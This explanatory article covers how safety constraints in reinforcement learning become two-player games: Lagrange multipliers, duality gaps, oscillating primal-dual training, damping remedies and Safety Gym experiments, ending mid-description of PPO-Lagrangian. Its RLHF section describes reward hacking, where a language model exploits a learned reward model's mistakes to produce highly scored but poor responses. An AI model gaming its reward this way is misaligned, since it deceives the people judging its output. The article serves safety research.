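# Turning safety constraints into two-player games during AI training

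## How a safety requirement becomes a game

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function scores the outcome as a number, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots. Reward alone doesn't prevent harm. If a dangerous shortcut earns more reward than a safe detour, training will tend to settle on the shortcut.

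One family of remedies turns training into a two-player game between the system being trained and an adversary that gains whenever the system breaks a safety requirement. Depending on the design, the adversary sets the penalty for harm, chooses the data on which the system's performance is measured, or searches for flaws in the reward function. "Player" is a mathematical term here, and in the most common design the adversary is a single number with a one-line update rule.

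### A robot among hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks built at OpenAI. In one task, a small robot must reach a series of goal positions on a floor with hazards, circles that it can enter but should not. The robot earns reward for approaching and reaching the goal. Each time step on which it does something unsafe adds a cost of 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and in the paper's experiments the expected total cost per episode may not exceed 25.

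The robot's policy, π, gives a probability to each action in each situation. J_R(π) is the policy's expected total reward, J_C(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the cost limit, here 25. Costs can measure many things besides contact with a hazard. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, has costs for breaking a speed limit, rising above a set height, touching the ground with the wrong limb and leaving a permitted area, and its users can tighten or loosen the limit.

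A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of such a task: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. A cost function and a limit make it a constrained Markov decision process, and the training problem becomes

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that meets the limit is called feasible. If there are several kinds of harm, each has its own cost and limit. The limit applies to an average, so a robot with a feasible policy may spend 60 steps among the hazards in one episode if it spends few in the others. Some stricter versions limit the probability of a high total cost or the mean cost of the worst episodes, but Ray and colleagues describe the constrained Markov decision process as the de facto standard.

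### Why a fixed penalty is hard to set

A simple approach is to replace the limit with a penalty, so that training maximizes J_R(π) − w·J_C(π) for some fixed weight w. *Safety Gym*, OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the benchmark, compares this to a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high and the fine low, reckless driving is profitable. The designer cares about the collision rate but has to choose a fine, and can't know in advance what rate a given fine will produce. Ray and colleagues write that a penalty that is too small teaches unsafe behavior, while one that is too severe may prevent the agent from learning anything.

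Sometimes no fixed penalty weight reliably produces the best policy within the safety limit. Suppose the robot can take a shortcut through the hazards, with a reward of 20 and a cost of 50, or a detour with a reward of 10 and no cost. If the limit on expected cost is 25, the best policy takes each route half the time, for an expected reward of 15 and an expected cost of exactly 25. With a fixed penalty weight w, the shortcut scores 20 − 50w and the detour scores 10. If w is below 0.2, training picks the shortcut every time, at twice the allowed cost. If w is above 0.2, it picks the detour every time and gives up a third of the attainable reward. At exactly 0.2, every mixture of the two routes has the same score, so maximizing the score need not lead to the even split.

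In *Position*, a paper that argues against fixed penalties, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove that the same jump occurs in the simple problem of minimizing cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a limit ε. Every penalty weight below 1 leads to the same point, which violates the limit, and every weight above 1 leads to another point, which satisfies it with far too much to spare.

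Their experiments show that finding a good penalty weight can take many training runs, even where one may exist. For a neural network that had to have at least half its parameters at zero, they needed seven complete training runs to find an acceptable penalty. In a classification task with a target of 70% for one average probability, they tried 20 weights across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they instead adjusted the weight during training, using the same 20 values as step sizes, 15 of them hit the target. The grid was coarse, and they acknowledge that a finer one might well have contained a suitable fixed weight.

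Reinforcement learning has the same problem. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained policies on eight standard tasks with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs for each. The best weight varied with the task and the cost limit. Even choosing the weight from these results did not guarantee that the average cost would match the limit. At a limit of 25, the chosen weight gave an average cost of 14.11 on a button-pressing task and 28.05 on a box-pushing task. Spoor and colleagues attribute the button-pressing result to smoothing in the curve they used to choose the weight.

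Ramirez and colleagues accept fixed penalties for soft preferences, where no clear threshold exists. They object to using them for requirements that nobody may trade away, because a developer can relax such a requirement by lowering a penalty weight, which looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit relaxes it openly.

### A price that moves

The game begins when the weight stops being a constant. Call it λ, the Lagrange multiplier, require it to be zero or more, and apply it only to the difference between cost and limit. The resulting function is the Lagrangian:

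L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The policy player raises L and the multiplier player lowers it. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) describes this as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

Maximizing L over policies, against an adversary that chooses λ to minimize it, is equivalent to solving the original constrained problem. If a policy exceeds the limit by 3, L equals J_R(π) − 3λ, which the adversary can lower indefinitely by raising λ. An excess of 0.001 has the same effect with a larger λ. If the policy stays under the limit, the bracket is negative and a positive λ would increase L, so the adversary chooses λ = 0, which leaves J_R(π). This equivalence requires an unbounded multiplier. If λ is capped at R, an excess of v reduces L by at most R·v, and a policy that violates the limit might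 gain enough reward to outweigh that penalty.

Training normally works on the game with the order of moves reversed:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

Here the price comes first and the policy responds to it. This order is convenient because, once λ has a value, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward minus λ times cost as the reward. After each round of policy training, the algorithm moves the price by the size of the violation:

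new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a small step size. Too much cost raises the price, and room to spare lowers it. *CSPO* (2026), a paper that proposes a refinement of the method, calls this primal-dual scheme the canonical first-order approach to constrained Markov decision processes. A fixed penalty is the special case η = 0. The extra computation is slight: Ramirez and colleagues measured about 5% more running time in one experiment and under 2% in another.

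### Saddle points and the duality gap

A saddle point is a policy and a multiplier from which neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. At the fork, the saddle point is choosing the route by a fair coin flip, with λ = 0.2. The shortcut is then worth 20 − 0.2 × 25 = 15 and the detour 10 + 0.2 × 25 = 15, so the policy can't gain by favoring either route. The adversary can't gain by changing λ because the coin flip's expected cost equals the limit. In general, the policy at a saddle point must be feasible, since otherwise the adversary would gain by raising λ, and it earns the highest reward of any feasible policy.

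Saddle points do not always exist. If the Lagrange multiplier is chosen first, the policy has the advantage of moving second, so it does at least as well in the game as in the constrained problem. The difference between the two values is the duality gap, and strong duality holds when the gap is zero. In the fork example, both values are 15. In the cosine problem with ε = 0.5, where lower is better, the best point within the limit has a value of 0.866, while the game with the multiplier chosen first has a value of 0.5.

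Choosing x at random closes that gap. If a fair coin decides between x = 0 and x = π/2, the expected cosine and expected sine are both 0.5, which meets the limit on average and matches the value of the game. Cotter and colleagues show that even when no single model forms a saddle point with any multiplier, a probability distribution over models usually does, and that with m constraints it needs at most m + 1 models. However, the limit then holds only on average over the draw, and in the cosine example half the draws break it badly.

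Reinforcement learning policies already contain randomness, so the theory offers stronger guarantees for them than for most neural network training. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that strong duality holds if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every limit with room to spare, J_C(π) < d, which is known as Slater's condition. In the fork example, the detour satisfies Slater's condition because its cost is 25 below the limit.

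Slater's condition, that some policy meets the limit with room to spare, keeps the multiplier λ finite. Such a policy adds λ times its spare room to L, so a very high λ would raise L, which the adversary is trying to lower. Cotter and colleagues show that the equilibrium λ is at most the range of possible rewards divided by the spare room. At the fork, this bound is 10/25 = 0.4, and the true value is 0.2. If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps growing indefinitely, and Ramirez and colleagues suggest treating that growth as a warning that the requirement may be impossible.

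The proof by Paternain and colleagues describes a policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action, instead of by its weights. Reward is far from convex as a function of the weights, but total reward and total cost depend only on these frequencies, and do so linearly. Any blend of two policies' frequencies is also achievable by some policy. The problem is therefore a linear program over a convex set, so the duality gap is zero.

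This result covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. If the network can match any policy to within an error e, the gap is at most a constant times e/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, the error is multiplied by 100. Paternain and colleagues concede that many networks in use don't meet this assumption, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. Their convergence result also assumes that the learning algorithm comes close to the best policy for every penalty weight. They tested the theory on a grid where an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap practically disappeared when they used an exact solver for the inner problem, and shrank more slowly when they used single approximate steps. With the crudest representation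 of the policy, the agent could not learn the task.

A zero gap means that the optimal values match, but it doesn't guarantee that the right multiplier produces the right policy. At the fork, λ = 0.2 makes every policy equally good, including the one that always takes the shortcut. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a less artificial example, in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in another. Choosing between the available moves at random solves the task, but no fixed weighting of the rewards singles out that solution, because at the correct multipliers all three regions give the same weighted reward. The paper proves that an agent whose multipliers keep changing while it acts will meet the requirements over time, but also that the policy at an arbitrary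 stopping point can't be relied on. In practice, the multipliers and the policy may keep changing in response to each other instead of settling.

### Learned rewards and learned costs

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer from a language model, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from human judgments. The policy is the language model, the situation is a prompt x, and the action is a whole response y. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model r(x, y), to score responses in a way that predicts those choices. They usually model the probability that a person prefers one response to another as a function of the difference between their scores. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores.

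The reward model is only an approximation of human judgment, and hard optimization finds its mistakes. Reward hacking is the name for the result: responses that score well and that people would judge poor. The usual brake is a KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, normally the same model before this stage of training. The objective becomes

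maximize the expected value of r(x, y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where the average of the logarithm is the divergence and β sets the strength of the brake. β is commonly a fixed weight, with the drawbacks of one, and the penalty limits all drift from the reference model, harmful or harmless.

Developers bring a safety requirement into the game by training a cost model on human judgments of harm. J_C(π) is then the average score the cost model gives the policy's responses, and the game between policy and multiplier is unchanged. Ray and colleagues anticipated this step when they responded to critics who said that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behavior from the reward to the cost. They replied that costs can be learned from human data just as rewards can, and conjectured that a cost for striking a person would transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling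 a particular widget. The critics are still partly right, because the multiplier enforces a limit on the cost model's score even when that score is wrong.

### Adversaries that choose data or rewards

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) gives the adversary control of the data. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over one distribution, and a model with a good average can still fail on a rare kind of input. In DRO the designer first fixes an uncertainty set U, a collection of distributions that the model might face, such as all mixtures of several data sources or everything within a given distance of the training data. Writing J_R(π; Q) for the expected reward when prompts come from distribution Q, and treating loss as negative reward, the game is

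max over π, min over Q in U, of J_R(π; Q).

How useful the game is depends on the choice of U. With only one member in U, the game reduces to ordinary training, while a very large U lets the adversary put all its weight on mislabeled or absurd inputs.

This game is closely related to the Lagrangian one. As Cotter and colleagues point out, minimizing the largest of several losses is the same as minimizing a number ξ subject to each loss staying below ξ. In the Lagrangian of that problem, the multipliers have to add up to 1, since otherwise changing ξ could lower the total without limit. These multipliers are the adversary's weights on the data sources. However, weights that add up to 1 cannot grow without bound, so DRO cannot impose an infinite penalty for a violation. It finds the lowest achievable worst-case loss, which may still be high.

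The adversary may also choose the reward function. Let ℛ be the set of reward functions that fit the human comparisons about equally well, and write J_r(π) for the expected score under one of them:

max over π, min over r in ℛ, of J_r(π) − J_r(π_ref).

The second term is needed because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Without a reference policy, the adversary could lower every score by the same amount, which wouldn't show that the policy is any worse. A policy does well in this game if it beats the reference under every plausible reading of the human data, so the game penalizes exploiting a quirk of one reward model.

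A related design leaves the policy out at first and attacks the reward model. An attacker network searches for responses that the reward model overrates, and developers add these responses to the reward model's training data. The reward model is the first player, and it minimizes the largest error that the attacker can expose.

Designers can combine adversaries, though not always safely. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and Zhou, 2025) studies policies that must meet a cost limit in the worst of several possible environments. Strong duality generally fails in this setting, so training with a multiplier may miss the best feasible policy. The frequency argument of Paternain and colleagues relies on a single environment, but here the worst environment can change with the policy. Ma and colleagues therefore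 drop the multiplier and work on the constrained problem directly.

Each guarantee below presupposes that training reaches a solution of the game.

| Game | Adversary | What the adversary may change | What a solution would guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian constrained reinforcement learning | A multiplier λ ≥ 0 | The price of each unit of cost above the limit | Expected cost at or below d, with the highest reward that the limit allows |
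| Distributionally robust optimization | A chooser of data | The distribution of inputs, within the uncertainty set | The best attainable worst-case performance over every distribution in the set |
| Worst-case reward | A chooser of reward functions | The reward function, within the set that fits the human data | A margin over the reference policy at least as large as the game's value, if the true reward function is in the set |
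| Attack on the reward model | A generator of responses | The responses that the reward model must score | A ceiling on the reward model's error over all responses within the attacker's reach |

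## Why two learners can circle the solution

Gradient training can fail to reach a saddle point even in a game simple enough to solve by hand. In one such game, one player chooses a number x to make the product xy small, and the other chooses y to make it large. The only saddle point is x = 0, y = 0, where neither player can change the product by changing only their own number.

### A game that spirals outward

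In simultaneous training, both players take a step of size η along their own gradients, computed from the current x and y:

new x = x − ηy, new y = y + ηx.

Squaring and adding the two equations shows that x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² every round. With η = 0.1, the distance from the solution is multiplied by √1.01, or about 1.005. Starting from (1, 0), the players move to (1, 0.1), then (0.99, 0.2), and circle the origin about every 63 rounds. After 100 rounds they are 1.64 times as far from the solution as at the start. The distance grows because each step is at right angles to the line joining the players to the solution, so it follows a tangent to the circle and ends outside it. Smaller steps slow the drift but never reverse it. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) derive the same result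 for games with many variables before turning to language models.

The average of the points visited is much closer to the solution than the final point, because points on opposite sides of the origin largely cancel. Over the first 100 rounds, the average is 0.26 from the solution. With 10,000 rounds at a step size of 0.01, the final point is again about 1.65 away, but the average is within 0.01. The step size has to shrink as training gets longer. With 1,000 rounds at a step size of 0.1, the final point is 145 away and the average is 1.4 away.

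Each successive pair of choices is called an iterate. A method has average-iterate convergence if the average of the iterates approaches a saddle point, and last-iterate convergence if the final iterate does. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) restates the classical guarantee that the average converges when the players choose from convex sets, the payoff is linear in each player's choice, and both use no-regret algorithms, whose average result approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. There is no such guarantee for the last iterate, which contains the model developers normally deploy.

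Alternating steps stop the growth. If the x player moves first and the y player responds to the new x, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant. From (1, 0), the iterates follow a nearly circular ellipse, staying between 0.98 and 1.03 from the solution, and never converge. Alternation requires no extra computation, and Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) Is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, note that it has stronger convergence guarantees on strongly convex problems.

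### The right price with the wrong policy

The product game also turns up inside very simple safety problems. Suppose policy A has a reward of 10 and a cost of 10, policy B has a reward and a cost of 0, and the cost limit is 5. If p is the probability of using A, the Lagrangian is

L = 10p − λ(10p − 5).

The best feasible choice is an even mixture, with a reward of 5, and the matching multiplier is λ = 1. Substituting u = p − ½ and v = λ − 1 gives L = 5 − 10uv, which is the product game on a different scale. Using A too often raises λ. When p has come back down to ½, λ is well above 1, so p keeps falling. The cost is then under the limit, so λ falls too, and p starts to rise again once λ drops below 1.

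If the policy is fully optimized between multiplier updates, it jumps between two extremes instead of circling the solution. As at the fork between shortcut and detour, the best reply is always A if λ is below the critical value, here 1, and always B if λ is above it. Suppose λ starts at 0.9 and the multiplier step size is 0.04. The best reply is A, which exceeds the limit by 5, so λ rises by 0.2 to 1.1. Now the best reply is B, which is 5 under the limit, so λ falls back to 0.9 and the cycle repeats. Over any even number of rounds, the average cost is 5, the average reward is 5 and the average multiplier is 1, all exactly optimal. But each individual policy either has a cost of twice the limit or earns no reward, and which of the two comes last depends only on when training stops.

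Knowing the right multiplier in advance wouldn't help, because at λ = 1, as at the fork, pure A scores as well as the even mixture. Moskovitz and colleagues call it the "scalarization fallacy" to think one could find the best multipliers, fold them into a single reward and train on that. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but the best policy under a constraint may have to randomize. Moskovitz and colleagues allow an exception for limits near the highest or lowest attainable value, where a single reward dominates and a fixed combination comes close to the right answer.

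Developers could deploy the average itself as a mixture policy by saving every policy from training and drawing one at random each time. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and that the policy drawn may violate the limit badly. Averaging the saved networks' weights is no substitute, because the resulting network won't necessarily act like an average of the networks.

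Averaging over several runs can also hide the problem. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to move while keeping its height below a limit. The averaged learning curve looked stable, but in a single run the walker swung between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground.

### The multiplier as a spring

Some problems have built-in damping, so the multiplier λ settles. This analysis comes from *Constrained Differential Optimization* (Platt and Barr, 1988), which treated training as continuous motion. A small problem illustrates the method: minimize x²/2 subject to x ≥ 1. The solution is x = 1, with λ = 1.

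The violation is 1 − x, so the Lagrangian is x²/2 + λ(1 − x). Let x move downhill on it, and let λ grow at a rate of α times the violation. With a dot for the rate of change over training time,

ẋ = −x + λ, λ̇ = α(1 − x).

Differentiating the first equation gives ẍ = −ẋ + λ̇, and substituting the second gives

ẍ + ẋ + α(x − 1) = 0.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. The multiplier acts as the spring, with stiffness α, and the curvature of x²/2 provides the friction, with coefficient 1. Solutions of the form e^(rt) require r² + r + α = 0. When α > 1/4, the roots are complex, so the solutions oscillate.

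Suppose training starts at x = 0 and the penalty on violations starts at zero. With α = 4, x overshoots the limit and reaches 1.44, then falls back to 0.80, violating the constraint again before the swings die down. With α = 1, the turning points are 1.16 and 0.97. Above α = 1/4, raising α makes the swings larger and faster but doesn't make them fade sooner, because their size always shrinks like e^(−t/2).

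With many variables, the friction becomes a matrix equal to the curvature of the objective plus λ times the curvature of the constraint. Platt and Barr proved that if this matrix is positive definite, so that friction opposes motion in every direction, and the variables stay bounded, training settles at a point that meets the constraint. The product game has no curvature, so its players would circle at a constant distance in continuous time, but finite steps push them outward.

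The choice between A and B has no friction either, because reward and cost are both linear in p. The same is true of reinforcement learning in general if we describe a policy by how often it visits each state and action, as Paternain and colleagues did in their duality proof. The relationship between a neural network's weights and those frequencies is complicated, and it may add or remove friction.

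Platt and Barr ran into this problem in a task where a network had to recover a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column, from a noisy signal. The multipliers alone produced oscillations that never died out. Adding a quadratic penalty on violations damped the oscillations, and penalty weights from 0.02 to 2 worked.

### Adding friction

The simplest remedy is to slow down the multiplier. In the spring problem, any α up to 1/4 removes the oscillation, but x spends longer in violation. Starting from x = 0, x takes about 9.5 units of training time to come within 5% of the limit if α = 1/4, and about 58 if α = 0.05, and it violates the limit throughout. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) raises this long violation as an objection to convergence proofs that rely on a multiplier slower than the policy.

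Lowering the learning rate also works only if there is already some damping. In the product game, it just makes each cycle take longer. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, saw the same in simulated decision problems, where a higher learning rate made the oscillations faster but changing the rate didn't make them smaller.

Stooke and colleagues change the multiplier's update rule instead, so that λ responds to the change in the violation as well as to its size:

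λ̇ = α(1 − x) − βẋ.

Repeating the substitution gives

ẍ + (1 + β)ẋ + α(x − 1) = 0.

The friction rises from 1 to 1 + β, so x oscillates only if α > (1 + β)²/4. With α = 4, β = 3 is just enough to stop the oscillation. As x moves quickly toward the limit, the new term holds the multiplier back before it can overshoot. The new term is the proportional part of the PID controller that Stooke and colleagues tested on the Safety Gym robots.

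The augmented Lagrangian method gets the same friction by changing the objective. It keeps the multiplier but adds a quadratic penalty, here (c/2)(1 − x)², so that ẋ = −x + λ + c(1 − x). The equation of motion becomes

ẍ + (1 + c)ẋ + α(x − 1) = 0,

with c in the place of β. Since the penalty is zero at x = 1, it doesn't move the solution, and c can stay moderate where a penalty without a multiplier would need an ever larger weight. For inequality constraints the method switches the penalty off once there is enough room to spare. One drawback, which Stooke and colleagues point out, is that if the constraint is curved, the penalty adds a further term that can reduce the friction.

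### Optimistic steps

Optimistic methods apply a similar correction to discrete steps. Each player uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one, in effect estimating the next gradient by extrapolation. In the product game with step size 0.1, the players are 0.61 from the solution after 100 rounds and 0.08 from it after 500. With ordinary steps, they are 1.64 from it after 100 rounds.

Moskovitz and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for a general family of optimistic methods, provided the step size is small enough, and build a reinforcement learning algorithm based on these methods. Müller and colleagues object that the proof for constrained reinforcement learning applies to a hypothetical algorithm with no efficient implementation. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) presents an optimistic method whose final policy converges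 at a linear rate, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. According to Lu and colleagues, that result covers only one constraint, and its rate depends on constants that may be unbounded.

Developers usually prefer to leave the model's optimizer alone and make only the multiplier optimistic, but this can fail. Moskovitz and colleagues show that in the product game, one optimistic player and one ordinary player keep cycling if they move simultaneously. If the y player instead takes an optimistic step first and the x player responds to the new y with an ordinary step, the iterates spiral inward, by a factor of √0.99 per round when the step size is 0.1.

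Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien study this alternating scheme and prove that it is closely related to the augmented Lagrangian method. When the augmented Lagrangian method updates the model, it effectively uses the multiplier λ + c × violation. From one round to the next, this multiplier changes by η times the new violation plus c times the change in the violation. The optimistic multiplier follows the same update rule if it also weights the change by c. For equality constraints, the two methods therefore produce the same sequence of models if their starting multipliers are suitably matched, even with adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

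The two methods match less closely for a cost limit, which is an inequality. The rule that λ can't be negative enters them at different points, so their paths differ. They still have the same stable resting points, which under standard regularity conditions are the strict local solutions of the constrained problem. Optimistic ascent converges to these solutions at a linear rate if it starts close enough and has suitable step sizes. Putting more weight on the change in violation damps oscillations more, but too much weight makes the problem ill-conditioned and can slow training, so the weight still needs tuning.

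The equivalence also assumes one gradient step on the model per multiplier update. With several steps, every step after the first uses the ordinary Lagrangian with λ fixed, and Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in that case. Several steps are common in reinforcement learning, where popular algorithms take many gradient steps on each batch of experience.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, have since adapted the explicit method to reinforcement learning. They prove that the final policy comes within ε of both the best feasible reward and the constraint limit after on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations. By this bound, halving the error could take 64 times as many evaluations. The proof covers policies stored as tables and log-linear policies. They also report that the method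 performs comparably to strong existing methods with deep networks on simulated robots.

Entropy regularization smooths the jump between A and B by adding a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. This makes the best policy for each λ unique. With τ = 1, the best probability of using A is 73% at λ = 0.9, 50% at λ = 1 and 27% at λ = 1.1, so the right multiplier now produces the right policy. In larger problems the bonus usually moves the policy away from the true optimum, so τ has to be small, but then the policy changes with λ nearly as abruptly as before.

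In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu and colleagues combine the bonus with a slight decay of the multiplier at every step. For a method without an inner training loop, their best bound on the work needed to reach error ε is of order 1/ε^3.5, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about 11. The bound also doesn't require every state to have some chance of being the starting state, a common condition in earlier proofs. On a two-action problem much like the choice between A and B, a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating, while theirs reached the best feasible reward without violating the constraint.

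### Limits that have no gradient

All these methods use the slope of the constraint to update the model, but some constraints have no useful slope. If a limit applies to the share of people a classifier rejects, a tiny change in the weights usually changes no decisions, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Developers can replace the share with a smooth upper bound, such as the hinge loss, but training then enforces a limit on that bound, which may be much stricter than the original limit.

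Cotter and colleagues observed that only the model player needs a slope, since the multiplier player's update uses nothing but the size of the violation. Their proxy-Lagrangian game therefore gives the players different payoffs. Let g₀ be the loss, let gᵢ ≤ 0 be the true constraints, and let g̃ᵢ be smooth proxies that are never smaller than gᵢ. Then

the model player minimizes λ₀g₀ + Σ λᵢg̃ᵢ,

the multiplier player maximizes Σ λᵢgᵢ,

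where the weights λ₀, λ₁, … are non-negative and add up to 1.

This game is not zero-sum because the two payoffs differ. Suppose a model meets a true limit with room to spare while the proxy for that limit is still above zero. The proxy adds to the model player's loss, but the multiplier player gains by moving weight from the constraint to λ₀. This shift stops training from enforcing the proxy more strictly than the true limit requires.

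The separate payoffs make the game harder to solve because finding a Nash equilibrium, the counterpart of a saddle point in games that aren't zero-sum, is computationally hard in general. Cotter and colleagues settle for a weaker equilibrium. The model player has to do about as well as the best single model in hindsight. The multiplier player must meet a stricter condition, low swap regret, which means it could not have gained much by following any rule that consistently moved weight from one constraint to another.

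The result is a probability distribution over the models saved during training. It gives more probability to models from rounds with a high λ₀, when the multiplier player found the limits satisfied. As in the cosine problem, a single model may not be enough. Cotter and colleagues give another example for the ordinary Lagrangian, in which the loss is strictly concave on a rectangle and the feasible points form a triangle inside it. The model player's best reply is always one of the rectangle's corners, whatever the multipliers, and all four corners break the limits. To keep the mixture small, Cotter and colleagues measure the loss and violations of every saved model and solve a linear program for the best weights.

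One experiment tested the game on census data by training linear models to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Among people who earned that much, each group (women, men, Black people and white people) had to receive positive predictions at no less than 95% of the overall rate. An unconstrained model had a test error of 14.2%, and its rate for Black people was 81.6% of the overall one. Using the hinge proxy for both players overshot the target, raising the rate for Black people to 111% and the error to 15.5%. The proxy-Lagrangian game produced a mixture of three models with the same 14.2% error as the unconstrained model. The mixture met its limits on the training data, where the rates for Black people and women were both 95.0%, but narrowly missed them on the test data, where the rates were 94.9% and 94.4%.

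### When caution pays for violations

Averages also weaken the guarantees for agents that learn while deployed, when every training episode has real consequences. Theorists measure such learning by regret, the total shortfall over K episodes relative to the best feasible policy. They usually measure violations of a cost limit by summing J_C(πₖ) − d over all episodes, so an overcautious episode contributes a negative term that can cancel a violation in another. Alternating endlessly between A and B gives a sum of zero, although half of the episodes incur twice the allowed cost.

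Strong regret adds up only the violations, max(0, J_C(πₖ) − d), so episodes below the limit can't cancel them out. By this measure, the alternating agent accumulates 2.5 per episode on average, or 2,500 after 1,000 episodes. If an algorithm's strong regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, the share of episodes with violations above any fixed size shrinks toward zero, which the same growth in the usual measure would not guarantee.

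Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) resolved the open question of whether a Lagrangian method could achieve this. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, they proved a bound of order √K for a version of the augmented Lagrangian method. Their algorithm must start with a policy that is strictly within the limits, and a lower bound on its margin must be known. It follows this policy for a number of episodes to gather data before exploring further. They consider having such a policy realistic in many settings, such as a race car that stays well inside the track but may be arbitrarily slow. A greater practical drawback is that each later episode requires solving a harder optimization problem than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

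The 2024 paper by Müller and colleagues removes both burdens. It adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a decay term for the multiplier, and each episode takes about as much computation as in standard primal-dual training. The bound is weaker, of order K^0.93 rather than √K. For a million episodes, that is about 380,000 rather than 1,000, before constants. In a small random problem with five states and five actions, the standard method kept violating the limit indefinitely, while the regularized method's swings died down. Müller and colleagues tuned the settings for this test by experiment, because the values from their theorem were too pessimistic to show a benefit without very many episodes.

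Later that year, *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reached order √K with an efficient primal-dual method. Its multiplier switches between two values instead of changing gradually. It is zero if an optimistic estimate of the cost is within the limit, and a fixed high value if the estimate is above it. The policy can still learn despite these jumps because its learning algorithm is designed for losses that an adversary may change from one episode to the next. To set the high value, the designer has to know how far below the limits the safest policy's costs are.

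The proofs behind all three algorithms cover only problems with a finite number of states and actions, which excludes most robots and all large language models. They also guarantee safety only in most episodes. Müller and colleagues point out that an agent in an unknown environment must try an action at least once to learn that it is unsafe, unless it has further information.

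## The Safety Gym robots and their learned penalty

Much of the evidence on how Lagrangian training behaves with neural networks comes from simulated robots, often in Safety Gym or its successors. Safety Gym has three robots. Point turns and moves on a flat plane, Car steers by driving two wheels at different speeds, and Doggo walks on four legs with 12 joints. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a series of positions (Goal), pressing whichever button is highlighted (Button) and pushing a box onto a target (Push).

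Besides the hazard circles, the robots may have to avoid fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each environment's name gives the robot, the task and the level, so PointGoal1 is the Point robot doing the Goal task at level 1. Level 1 has some dangers and level 2 has many more. Together, these two levels have 18 environments with constraints. Another nine environments, at level 0, have no dangers, so developers can use them to check whether a robot learns the task at all. The simulator rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorizing one safe path.

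Safety-Gymnasium, a later benchmark, builds on this design with similar navigation tasks and adds running robots with a speed limit. Another later benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), builds on Safety Gym's code.

Ray and colleagues recommend three measurements: the final policy's reward, its cost, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over training divided by the number of steps. With a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, a run that meets the limit on average has a cost rate of at most 0.025. They acknowledge that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

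### PPO-Lagrangian, step by step

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy a little at a time. PPO-Lagrangian combines it with a Lagrange multiplier. Training repeats the following round:

1. The robot acts under its current policy for a fixed number of steps. Ray and colleagues used 30,000 steps for Point and Car, or 30 episodes, so a full run of 10 million steps had about 333 rounds.
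2. The algorithm averages the total cost per episode to estimate J_C(π). It raises λ if the estimate is above the limit d and lowers λ if it is below.
3. Two value networks predict future reward and future cost. By comparing these predictions with what happened, the algorithm gives each action a reward advantage A_R and a cost advantage A_C, which measure how much more reward or cost the action led to than the policy's average in that situation.
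4. The algorithm combines the two into a single score, (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ).
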